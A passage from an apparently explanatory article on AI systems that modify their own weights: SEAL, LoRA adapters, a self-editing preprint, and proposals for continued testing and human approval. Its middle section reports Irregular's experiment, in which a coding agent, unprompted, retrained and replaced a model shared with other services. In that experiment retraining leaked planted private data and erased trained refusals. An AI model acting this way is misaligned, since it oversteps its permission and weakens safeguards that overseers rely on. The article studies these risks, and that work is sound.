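1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of facts that follow from the text.
2. A training program updates a copy of the model on the notes.
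3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program keeps the notes that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more like them.

The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone. After two rounds of learning to write notes, it answered 47.0% correctly, slightly more than the 46.3% it reached with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

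In another test, SEAL chose the training examples and settings for learning a type of visual puzzle. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had practised choosing. But the researchers had picked puzzles that this small model could solve with the right settings, 11 for practice and 8 for the test. The result shows that a model can learn to choose good settings, but it is little evidence of how well the model would do on the full set of puzzles.

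SEAL's answers about earlier passages also got worse as it trained on new ones. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*, and a network with two weights shows the cause. Suppose the network answers question A by adding its weights and question B with the first weight alone. The right answers are 2 for A and 3 for B. Both weights start at 1, so A is correct. Training on B alone raises the first weight to 3, and the answer to A becomes 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, but training changes the second weight only if A is still in the data.

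Developers therefore mix old material with the new, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026). They also use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In a network layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the original table holds about 16.8 million weights. LoRA might add two narrow tables of 8 × 4,096, with 65,536 weights in total, or 0.4% as many. Removing the added weights, called an *adapter*, restores the original model exactly. Transformer says adapters handle small updates well but not large new skills.

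*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, describes a way for a model to change its own weights without training. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights received those weights, some graded answers to maths problems and a Python workspace without training tools. The model had at most 20 trial runs to check an edit, and could then submit or withdraw it.

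In eight reported sessions under the main procedure, the model submitted three edits. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Another raised it by 4 points, and the third by half a point, which could have been chance. Every session began from the original weights, so nobody has shown that such gains add up. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The Rio Times found no independent replication by 26 November 2026.

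### Assistants in service still have fixed weights

No widely used assistant appears to update its own weights while serving people. According to Transformer, praising a chatbot doesn't change its weights, and when Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting stored text. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues still described deployed models as "largely static". Cursor's Composer comes closest, but Cursor retrains and tests it between releases.

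Forgetting is one reason for this caution, and abuse is another. Transformer points out that if a model learned from every user's feedback at once, a few people could easily make it racist.

Google's Titans, a research design first published in December 2024, puts a small memory network beside a frozen main model. The memory network changes its weights during use whenever the input differs enough from what it predicted. If a company released an assistant like this, some of its weights would stay frozen while others kept changing, much like Neural-Fly's.

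### An agent that replaced its own model

A system that nobody designed to retrain itself may still do so if it includes an agent with the right tools. In September 2026 the security company Irregular published an experiment on this, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. The researchers loaded two copies of an *open-weights* model (one whose weights anyone can download and change) from the same file. One copy ran an application that translated plain English into a query language called kelp, and the other ran the coding agent that maintained the application.

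Irregular had invented kelp, so the application initially scored 0% on the test queries. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the model was from Alibaba's Qwen series and that the agent was told three things: users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries, it should make sure the application handled them, and it had full access to the command line. The request did not mention training. The agent traced the errors to the model it shared with the application, retrained it and replaced the old version. The new version would also run the agent in future sessions.

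Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update. Irregular's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Irregular had planted six invented pieces of sensitive information in the training material. As well as translating kelp, the retrained model could reproduce three of them, including a fake home address, without access to the source. In another test, the researchers first trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional companies, then asked the agent to fix an application that refused too often. The agent generated its own training examples, and training on them removed the refusal. These changes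 affected every service that used the shared model.

Irregular is an AI security company, so it benefits if people worry about this. It also built the setting to make retraining possible. The agent had the weights, the training tools and permission to deploy, and it faced a language no model had seen before. Few companies today are likely to combine all these conditions. Retraining was a reasonable way to do what the agent had been asked, and a human engineer might have done the same. But the engineer would probably have known that other services used the same file, and could have asked before replacing it.

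### What a test before release is worth

A test before release measures an agent in one state. If the agent changes in service, the result holds only as long as the changes don't affect the tested behaviour. On its first day, Shao's coding agent would have met a requirement to refuse 95% of harmful requests, but after three rounds of fixing software it would have fallen 40 percentage points short.

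Developers could test how the agent changes, as the iLet trial did for insulin doses. They would run many copies through different simulated histories and test each one at the end. This should work where histories are similar, as they may be in a narrow customer-service job. But the iLet can only adjust doses within fixed limits, while an agent's memory can hold any text, so even a large sample of histories would cover much less of what could happen than the iLet trial did.

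Chen and colleagues want evaluation to continue throughout an agent's life. Tallam suggests setting the schedule by the least visible part that is still changing, so an agent that retrains every night would need more frequent tests than one that only edits its instruction file. Regular tests suit the slow decline that Shao and colleagues saw in retraining, but are less suited to sudden changes. With a test every 50 rounds, the refund agent would have passed at round 50 and not been tested again until round 100, 40 rounds after its collapse. Testing after every stored memory would find the fault sooner, but if each customer's agent has its own memory, each agent needs its own tests.

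If an agent stores a bad memory, summarises it into a rule and then writes a tool that follows the rule, deleting the memory leaves the rule and the tool in place. To undo all three, the developer needs a record of which items came from which. Chen and colleagues found little research that tests whether such repairs last once the agent starts learning again.

Another response is to limit what can change. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* proposes freezing the main model and letting the agent modify only a small adapter and the surrounding software, which keeps a version history. Each modification must pass an "anytime-valid" statistical test, whose error rate stays the same however often someone checks the results. This matters for a system that keeps testing itself. If an ordinary test has a 5% error rate, checking the results after each of ten equal batches of data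 and stopping at the first significant one raises that rate to about 19%.

The design makes changes easy to undo, but a small change can have a large effect. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit of that size could presumably do as much harm. Freezing the main model doesn't guarantee safety either, since memory and workflow made Shao's agents less safe without any change to the weights. Catching harmful changes therefore depends mainly on the statistical test, which can detect only the faults it measures.

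Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may modify a model and whether anyone may put the result into service. In its experiment, the agent could have retrained a model and stored it where no live service would load it, and someone would then have tested it and approved or rejected it. The tests would have had to cover more than the original complaint, because a model that had memorised a home address or stopped refusing a request it used to refuse could still have translated "kelp" correctly. If the agent and the application had used separate copies of the model, a bad repair would have affected only one of them.

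Fan and colleagues also ask for a person to approve every model that has rewritten itself. Their sessions took roughly a few hours each, and a small team could review one candidate model in that time. The team could not approve every memory that thousands of agents store in a day, so people would have to review only the changes that carry the most authority, such as a new rule about refunds or a tool that can spend money.
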